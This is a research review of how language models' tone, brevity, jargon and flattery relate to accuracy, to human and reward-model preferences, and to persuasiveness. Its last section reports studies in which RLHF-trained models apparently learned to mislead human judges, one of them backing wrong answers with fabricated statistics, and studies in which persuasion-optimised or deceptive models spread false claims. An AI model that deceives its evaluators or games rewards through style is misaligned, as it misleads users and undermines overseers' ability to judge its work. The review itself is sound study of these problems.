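Matching the tone to the subject did not make the models more accurate about facts either. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, models trained on warm answers throughout did as well as or better than those trained on matched tones. The matched tones helped with honesty, measured by whether a model contradicts its usual answers when a prompt pushes it to. Honesty scores were 42% against 27% for Llama, 51% against 22% for Qwen3 and 62% against 55% for DeepSeek. All three models' honesty scores fell after training on warm answers throughout.

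The team then added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to the questions. These additions did not reduce the warm models' accuracy more than the original models'. On a set of medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering, while the warm version's fell from 53% to 49%. This contrasts with the Oxford results for sad users and suggests that the harm depends on how developers train for warmth.

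One preliminary run had the opposite result. The researchers trained a small Qwen model by rewarding it for empathy, without using donated conversations. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%, while its MedQA score rose by 2 points. The reward included an accuracy rating, but the model that gave it had no correct answers to check against.

### Telling a model how to speak

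Developers can also change a model's manner with an instruction instead of retraining, which avoids any damage from retraining. Shi and colleagues compared eight such instructions. The plainest was to answer "directly and concisely", without emotional language. Another used the Oxford team's description of a very warm friend. A third, "accuracy first", allowed warmth where appropriate but prohibited agreeing with wrong claims.

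| Test | GPT-4o mini: plain | Very warm | Accuracy first | Llama-8B: plain | Very warm | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 82% | 81% | 85% | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 62% | 73% | 66% | 69% | 68% |
| MedQA | 76% | 73% | 77% | 55% | 43% | 59% |
| School mathematics | 92% | 85% | 89% | 39% | 65% | 45% |
| Honesty under pressure | 12% | 44% | 66% | 50% | 38% | 85% |

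The plain instruction beat the very warm one in seven of the ten comparisons, but some of the exceptions are large. Llama did far better at mathematics with the warm instruction, perhaps because the detailed text helped it organise its work. GPT-4o mini's drop on TriviaQA may be partly due to the marking, which required matching words and could penalise a correct but chattier answer.

The "accuracy first" instruction beat the plain instruction in eight of the ten comparisons, even though it allowed some warmth. The plain instruction also asked the model to focus on accuracy, but did not mention correcting the user. Telling a model what to do about false claims seems to have helped more than telling it to sound plain.

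### Telling a model to be brief

An instruction to be brief can leave a model too few words to correct a mistake. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested this for Giskard, a company that evaluates AI systems. They asked 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, including some based on satire or other false reports. For example, they asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. They gave each model a neutral instruction in one condition and an instruction to be concise, such as "Answer the question briefly", in the other.

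The instruction to be concise made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The French question shows why this might happen. The shortest reply that fits the question is the name of a country, but a correct reply has to explain that no such plan exists. A reader who took the bare name as a sign of precision would trust the worse answer. But the result concerns questions with false premises, and a short answer to a question without one has less to leave out.

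*Phare* is also hard to compare with the Oxford experiment, where the cold models were concise and did not become less accurate. Those models had learned to leave out pleasantries but keep the facts, whereas an instruction to answer in a few words can force a model to leave out facts too.

Asking for brief answers can improve accuracy on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 31 models on 1,485 problems. The request for brevity cut the median length of large models' responses from 197 to 78 tokens (words or parts of words) and raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. The gain appears to apply to the 7.7% of problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. If nothing changed on the other problems, the overall gain would be about 2 points. Because the 7.7% were chosen for large models' poor results,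 accuracy on them had more room to rise than to fall, so part of the gain may have come from the selection.

Developers can also train a model to be brief. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images and were trained on selected data to give shorter answers. Their accuracy remained competitive, and almost none of the reduction in length came from refusing to answer. But the quality of the selected data may have offset any harm brevity did to accuracy.

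Whether short answers look more accurate depends partly on how answers are scored. Suppose each statement a model makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with one statement is free of errors 95% of the time, but an answer with ten is free of errors only 60% of the time. The short answer is safer to accept as a whole, even though each statement is equally reliable. Under a rule like the Oxford one, where any correct part is enough, the long answer would have the advantage.

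*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested a system that answered from supplied documents, checking whether the documents supported what it wrote. Concise answers scored better at first, but the order reversed after adjusting for length, with 0.82 for wordy answers, 0.79 for neutral ones and 0.71 for concise ones. Concise answers had apparently done well partly because they claimed less. The test covered only 150 answers, though, and an instruction to be concise works by shortening answers, so adjusting for length removes much of its effect. An answer supported by its documents can also be wrong if the documents are wrong.

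### Judging a model by its manner

A person choosing between two versions of Qwen-32B would be better off with the plainer one, which was right 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the warm one. Tone is a much less reliable guide for choosing between different models, because accuracy in the Oxford experiment depended more on the model than on its warmth. The warm GPT-4o answered 88% of questions correctly, while the original versions of the other four models got between 71% and 83% right. The two teams retrained only models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in newer models is unknown.

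Most people use one chatbot and see its tone change from answer to answer. None of these experiments compared plain and warm answers from the same model, which would be the useful comparison for them. A chatbot might sound plain when the question is easy or mathematical, and warm when the user is upset. Its plain answers could then be right more often even if plainness had no effect on accuracy. If developers match the tone to the task, as Shi and colleagues propose, a direct answer may indicate that the question was about logic or law, but not that the answer is correct.

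## What users and reward models favour

The warm and cold models in the Oxford experiment got their manner from answers that researchers had rewritten to sound warm or cold. Commercial chatbots get much of theirs from preference data, so the register people choose affects how they sound. One 2025 study found that the answers people chose sounded slightly less like a person than the ones they rejected. Another study from that year found that people mostly disliked added jargon, while reward models accepted it about half the time.

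### A score for human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, devised a score called HumT, short for human-like tone. It builds on the fact that some sentences sound natural after "she said" but odd after "it said". A language model can calculate how probable any text is, so the researchers had GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, compare the two cases:

HumT = log [ P(answer after "he said" or "she said") / P(answer after "it said") ]

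The score is positive for answers that are more typical of a person and negative for answers that are less so. If GPT-2 finds "Hello!" 1.5 times as probable after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said", the score is log 1.5, or 0.41. A line of code that is half as probable after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said" would score log 0.5, or −0.69. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, so a friendly closing line in a long answer doesn't affect the score.

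To check the score, four students judged whether each of 60 model answers and 60 web texts seemed to come from a human-like source. They agreed substantially, and the texts they considered human-like scored higher on average. The students worked on related research and were familiar with the project, so ordinary users might judge some texts differently.

Answers with high HumT scores contained more personal pronouns, especially "I", and more warm words. Answers with low scores were longer and had longer sentences, more long words, more numbers and more analytical language. A low score therefore reflects the impersonal, unemotional and technical parts of the machine-like register, but not its terseness.

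### Which answers people chose

Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of chosen and rejected answers in five collections of preference data. Three were meant for training models. The other two, LMSys and PRISM, came from people trying out chatbots. LMSys contains votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and PRISM contains choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries.

In all five collections, the chosen answers had a lower average score than the rejected ones. The gap was largest in PRISM, where chosen answers averaged 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08. (The paper's text swaps these figures, but its conclusion requires this order.) Undoing the logarithm gives ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08, so the chosen answers were about 4% less human-like. This difference is small, though with hundreds of thousands of examples even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The averages also do not show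 how often the less human-like answer was chosen.

Greetings were an exception in PRISM, where the chosen replies were 3% more human-like than the rejected ones, although this difference was not significant. In LMSys, answers about life advice and creative writing were more human-like overall than answers about coding. But within every topic, the chosen answers were less human-like than the rejected ones, although the difference for mathematics was not significant. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

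People may not have chosen these answers for their tone, because the two answers in a pair usually came from different models and differed in content. When one user asked how to make some code asynchronous, the rejected answer began with a cheerful offer of help and the chosen one with a list of methods. When another asked a model's age, the rejected answer gave it as 30 and the chosen one identified the model as an AI. In both pairs, the less human-like answer was also more useful or more truthful.

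Length could explain part of the result, since less human-like answers tended to be longer and people often prefer longer answers. One of the five collections of preference data, UltraFeedback, consists of an AI's judgements rather than people's. The finding is good evidence that preference data push models away from a human-like tone, but weaker evidence that people dislike the tone itself.

### Training a model to sound less human

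Cheng and colleagues then trained a model on this preference, using a method they called DumT. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 pairs in which the chosen answer had the lower HumT score. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the chosen answer in each pair and less likely to produce the rejected one, without a separate reward model. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 500 pairs picked at random.

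The original model's answers were the most human-like, followed by the control's and then the DumT model's. Nobody had selected the control's training pairs for tone, so its drop from the original is the study's most direct sign that ordinary preference data can shift a model's register.

The researchers also checked whether the training had harmed the model, using RewardBench, a test in which a model has to favour the better of two given answers. The DumT model scored 70%, compared with 68% for the control and 65% for the original. These averages hide large changes in both directions:

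| Part of RewardBench | Original | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54% | 91% | 81% |
| Easy chat questions | 91% | 22% | 12% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 74% | 74% | 49% |
| Dangerous requests to refuse | 72% | 88% | 96% |

The gain in mathematics probably comes from the style of the answers rather than better mathematics. In that part of the test, 94% of the wrong answers contained "I" and almost none of the correct ones did, so a model that avoids "I" will pick the correct answer without checking the working. On the chat questions, the better answers were more human-like, and the DumT model did badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test may measure style more than ability, so the overall score is poor evidence that DumT preserved accuracy.

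People in the United States also compared the DumT model's answers with the original model's. Three people judged each pair of answers to 500 questions for which the DumT answer was clearly less human-like. The majority preferred DumT for 40% of the questions and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DumT did best on questions from PRISM (44% against 35%), many of which concern contested values.

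People may want fewer pleasantries without wanting machine-like prose. Some participants found the DumT answers "less wordy" or "more to the point", and one disliked the original model's expression of sympathy because an AI has no feelings. Others preferred the original because it was friendlier. Nobody in the published comments praised the DumT model for sounding like a machine. When the researchers tried to get a similar result by instructing a model to sound less human, participants disliked its answers because they often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic".

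### Votes for a cheerful tone

Other votes from Chatbot Arena suggest the opposite. Users of the website, now called Arena, enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an analysis for Arena, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) used a Google model to sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The model classed an answer as neutral if it was calm, factual and objective, with little emotion, which is close to the emotional flatness of machine-like language.

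Answers in every other tone except negative beat neutral ones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this last result to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

The two analyses of Arena votes measured different things. An answer can be positive without sounding like a particular person, as in "This is an excellent method for beginners." Across the datasets that Cheng and colleagues studied, human-like tone correlated only moderately with warmth (r = 0.45) but strongly with social closeness (r = 0.87). Users may therefore like enthusiasm but not chattiness. The votes also came from different periods. The LMSys collection dates from 2023, and newer models had become more expressive by 2025, so the cheerful answers may have come from better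 models.

The evidence that users favour machine-like language is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found a preference for less personal answers, but Chen and colleagues found a preference against unemotional ones, and machine-like language is both impersonal and unemotional. To find out which trait matters more, researchers would have to vary the two separately in answers with the same content.

### Style control in rankings

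Arena ranks models by votes, and a model can climb the ranking through style alone. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a correction called style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The site's operators first published it as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that is accurate but terse and another that is less accurate but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. A single score can't show that the first is better in substance and the second in style.

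The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to the style feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The difference in length is divided by the combined length of both answers, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02).

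Suppose the flowery model beats the terse one in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 inside the brackets. If style contributes 0.70 to that total, the flowery model's strength must be 0.29 lower than the terse model's. If both models wrote in the same style, the flowery model would win about 43% of votes.

Length had by far the largest effect of the features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis to the formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. A positive tone still had an advantage after they accounted for each model's strength, so better models being more cheerful is not the only reason cheerful answers win votes. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site that Meta had customised the experimental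 Maverick "to optimize for human preference".

Users of another site also favoured longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons that users made during ordinary conversations with chatbots. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, a cue unrelated to wording can also make an answer seem better.

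In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. Together with the votes, this suggests that preference data would teach a model to avoid terseness, which is typical of machine-like language.

Style control can remove the effect of substance along with that of style. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. The formula attributes some of the improvement to length. Li and colleagues recommend randomised experiments because votes alone cannot separate the effects of style and substance.

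The effects of style also depend on the task. Arena's *FAQ* says the current ranking method includes style control, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site stopped using it by default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on these models differently. In May 2026 the site added corrections for two other biases in votes from its ordinary chats, including one in favour of the answer on the left. All of these corrections apply to the published ranking, so developers who train models on the raw votes have to make their own.

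### Isolating jargon by rewriting twice

Votes between different models can't separate the effect of jargon from the effects of everything else that goes with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features (jargon, length, list formatting, flattery or vagueness). For jargon, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena.

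GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with technical terms, and rewrote the result again in plain words. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and set the original aside. For the boiling-water question, the steps might look like this:

1. Original answer: "At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, because air pressure is lower there."
2. Rewritten with jargon: "At 3,000 m, reduced ambient pressure depresses the saturation temperature of water to about 90 °C."
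3. Rewritten in plain words: "At 3,000 metres, water boils at about 90 °C because the air presses on it less."

When GPT-4o rewrites an answer to change its vocabulary, it might also fix an error, drop a detail or smooth out the grammar. If the researchers had compared the jargon version with the original, they could have mistaken the effects of these changes for an effect of jargon. The final comparison instead uses two rewritten versions, so these side effects should largely cancel out. They may not cancel completely, because the plain version was rewritten twice and the jargon version only once.

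The researchers used two measures. For each pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model gives the jargon version a higher score and 0 if it does not. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people prefer the jargon version and 0 if they do not. For N pairs:

- Skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers jargon. The same calculation with hᵢ gives the human skew.
- Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|, the share of pairs in which the reward model and most people disagree.

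Suppose there are ten pairs, and people prefer the jargon version in two of them while the reward model prefers it in five. The human skew is 20% and the model's is 50%. If the model's five include both of the people's two, they disagree about three pairs, so miscalibration is 30%. If the model's five include neither, they disagree about seven pairs, so miscalibration is 70%. Skew measures how often a model prefers jargon, and miscalibration measures how often its preference differs from people's. This is not calibration in the usual sense, since neither measure involves confidence or correct answers.

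### People and reward models on jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. People preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. The models' rankings differed from the human majority's preference in more than half of the pairs.

The reward models scored jargon higher slightly less than half the time, although people usually disliked it. Training a language model on these scores would not necessarily teach it to use more jargon, but would do little to discourage the habit.

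The reward models' choices also had little relation to people's. The models disagreed with people just over 50% of the time, while a model that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree about 49% of the time (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). Some disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other, but only about 23% of individual votes on the jargon pairs went against the majority.

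To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for list formatting. The imbalance for jargon is slight, and chance alone could explain it if fewer than about 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon.

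The gap between 54.4% and 20.9% suggests that people do not choose jargon for its own sake. In ordinary data, jargon may appear mostly in answers that are more detailed or come from better models, and people choose those answers for their other merits. When GPT-4o changed only the vocabulary, most people preferred plain words. A reward model is trained only on which answer people chose, so it can learn to score jargon highly.

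The same seems to be true of length. People preferred an artificially lengthened answer in only 33.7% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for the reward models, even though longer answers usually win on Scale AI's site. People may like long answers because they tend to contain more information, but dislike padding.

Another experiment shows that a reward model can learn a preference for style from a small share of its training data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes adding pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one was in bold. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data, and similar pairs with lists made up another 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The added pairs were unusually clear examples because only the formatting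 could explain the choice. Natural data are less consistent but may contain far more examples.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models as judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models preferred flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of whether a model behaves as intended.

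### Preferring an answer and believing it

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which answer was more likely to be correct, and people may not prefer the answer they think is correct. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, for example, jargon made the source seem more expert but did not make complete explanations more satisfying. The human skew of 20.9% therefore doesn't show whether jargon raises, lowers or has no effect on perceived accuracy.

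Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so the belief that machine-like answers are more accurate can influence a model only as far as it influences those choices. If people think terse answers are more accurate but find them unhelpful, the training data may still favour long ones.

Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring belief when they analysed conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The AI's more convincing answers were less warm and less intimate than its less convincing ones, but they did not differ significantly in human-like tone. The AI was trying to change views that people already held firmly, so these findings may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for a fact.

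### Teaching a reward model that jargon can lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples to the training data. For jargon, they found pairs in which neither answer contained any, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer with jargon, and paired the result with the original chosen answer. The plain answer is always the preferred one in these new pairs, so a reward model that scores jargon highly makes errors on them, which training then corrects. They fine-tuned each reward model on 750 such pairs and 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, and treated the other features in a similar way.

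| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The repair clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. Errors on list formatting and flattery rose slightly, but both intervals include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so making them favour either one less made their choices less like people's.

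Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. This is only modestly reassuring, because a model can pass much of that test by recognising style. A combined repair for length, jargon and vagueness lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9% and reduced the skew for jargon to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% found in people.

The repair for jargon alone brought the skew even closer, to about 21.7%. But a reward model can match people's overall rate without learning when they welcome jargon. If it picked the jargon version at random 21.7% of the time, it would disagree with people in about 34% of pairs, down from 49% before the repair. That 15-point improvement is nearly as large as the 17.1 points the researchers measured. The reward models may have learned to mark jargon down everywhere, because it always loses in the training pairs. They could then wrongly penalize an answer to an engineer who needs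 the exact term.

### Other ways to remove style from the score

Newer methods avoid some of this retraining, and researchers often test them on cases where judging by style would pick the wrong answer. This is a stricter test than agreement with people because one answer is correct. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do no better than chance on the Hard part of RM-Bench, which is built from such cases.

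In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each training pair affects a reward model's errors on a test, then gave more weight to pairs that reduce them. Accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points, close to the 13.2-point gain from SteerRM, which instead suppresses style-related features inside the reward model. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed about the same, so it must have fallen on other parts of the test, perhaps because style is sometimes a valid cue that the reward model could no longer use. The researchers also traced a loss on safety questions to a small group of training pairs.

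*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five features that a program can count, including length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, without retraining the reward model. Reward models can favour the exclamation mark in replies such as "Sure!", which would push a language model towards a friendly register rather than a machine-like one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models also respond to something harder to count, which is how typical an answer is of a particular language model. This explained about 1% of the variation in their rankings of answers on average, but between 4% and 16% for individual models.

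*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last step of the reward model. A reward model first turns an answer into a list of numbers, then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. As a much simplified example, suppose the score is 3 × quality + 2 × length. A good short answer with quality 2 and length 1 scores 8, and a weaker long one with quality 1 and length 3 scores 9. Removing the weight on length changes the scores to 6 and 3, so the better answer scores higher.

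Real reward models don't store an answer's length in one place, so the researchers estimated which combination of the model's internal numbers rises and falls with length. They did the same for wordiness, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emojis. For each new set of answers, the method picks the features that most affect the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred. It then reduces each feature's effect on the scores by an amount that depends on a limit on lost accuracy.

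Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another test of bias. On a set of Arena votes in which style conflicted with people's choices, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so style no longer biased the models towards the answers people rejected, but the models still did not reliably pick the ones people preferred.

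Liu and colleagues also used one reward model, before and after the edit, to train two small language models. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the answers:

| Language model | Trained with | Words per answer | Flattery | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No further training | 274 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original reward model | 331 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
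| Llama-3.2-3B | No further training | 301 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original reward model | 318 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

Training with the original reward model made both language models wordier and more flattering, and training with the edited one largely prevented this without lowering quality. The experiment tests whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the answers of the models trained with it, which the two studies from 2025 did not do for tone or jargon. But another language model rated the answers for general quality instead of counting factual errors, and jargon was not among the seven features.

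## Models that become more convincing without becoming more accurate

If readers believe machine-like answers more than others, a model could exploit the stereotype by using a machine-like register for its mistakes. This could happen in three ways:

- Developers train a model on people's approval, and it learns whatever wins approval, including ways of making mistakes look right.
- An operator, meaning a person or company that deploys a model and writes its standing instructions, asks it for an authoritative manner.
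- A model chooses the register that it expects a listener to believe.

Researchers have good evidence that models can become more convincing while becoming less accurate, and that people often fail to notice. That evidence mostly concerns what models say, especially how many facts they offer, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of machine-like register.

### Training on people's approval

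Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a language model with a reward model. If the people judging the answers overlook some mistakes, the language model can score better by making its mistakes harder to notice instead of making fewer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to show that this happens in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

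The researchers used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run their own tests.

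For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because the students also relied mostly on simple tests. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

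| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

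After one of the training runs, people misjudged more than half of the answers in the reading task, which is worse than chance. The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and offered more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Numbers are one feature of machine-like language, but the researchers did not report whether the model used them more often after training.

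These results are no longer good evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and very likely to reward the wrong behaviour. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

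The reasoning behind the experiment still holds. A model trained on approval gains from any mistake that its judges can't see. But we can't tell from Wen and colleagues' figures how often ordinary training has this effect, or how large the effect is.

### Selecting for persuasion

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who deliberately made models more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

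The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. With two open Llama models, this method increased the change in participants' opinions by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Learning from persuasive examples does not always make a model less accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, while persuasion did not change significantly.

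The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had retrained the model between these dates using methods that outsiders can't examine, so it is unclear from this comparison whether training on users' approval caused either change.

### Many facts, some of them false

The more persuasive models made more factual claims. Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point change in participants' opinions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Participants therefore saw about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive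 combinations and about 0.9 in an average conversation.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy was probably a side effect, because a model that tries to produce many supporting facts is more likely to run out of true ones.

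In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the advantage depends on producing so much text. They had AI models compete with people, including finalists and semifinalists from major debating competitions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, so that it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 almost at once.

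The limited AI changed opinions by 4.2 points less than the unlimited one and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. On 100-point scales, participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less, but they rated it 7.5 points more human-like. Short messages are therefore not always machine-like. Here they were less convincing, as short explanations were in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. However, the limited AI replied more slowly and made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unlimited AI, so brevity alone may not explain the difference in persuasiveness.

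A confident manner did not explain the AI's advantage either. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these differences, its advantage did not shrink.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that it had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Readers may take the number of facts as a sign of quality without being able to check them. Machine-like register is suspected of having a similar effect, but it doesn't always accompany a large number of facts, since a friendly answer can be full of them and a terse answer has room for only a few.

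### An operator who wants a convincing answer

An operator can make a model more persuasive by changing its instructions, without any training. In the 2025 experiments, models told to provide facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The instruction to provide facts and evidence also made the models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

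Nobody told the models to say anything false in these comparisons, so an operator who asks for a well-informed manner could get more false claims without meaning to. But the instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their manner, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of an authoritative tone.

Steyvers and colleagues came closer to testing tone, finding that the phrase "I am sure" raises people's confidence in an answer. An operator could raise belief in wrong answers the same way, by telling the model to express certainty throughout.

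*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate deception. Its 1,192 American participants rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. An AI then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could change their ratings. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants also saw a short explanation that GPT-3 had written to support each label.

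A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation.

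Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. But if participants were already leaning towards the right answer, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings.

The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, reading level, emotional tone or subjectivity, so the experiment is a better test of false content but can't show whether machine-like register helps a deceiver. In a later analysis of the deceptive explanations, when the AI called a true headline false, belief in the headline was about 0.3 points higher for every ten extra words in the explanation. This is weak evidence that shorter false explanations are sometimes more convincing, because length made no significant difference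 for false headlines and the researchers did not assign lengths at random.

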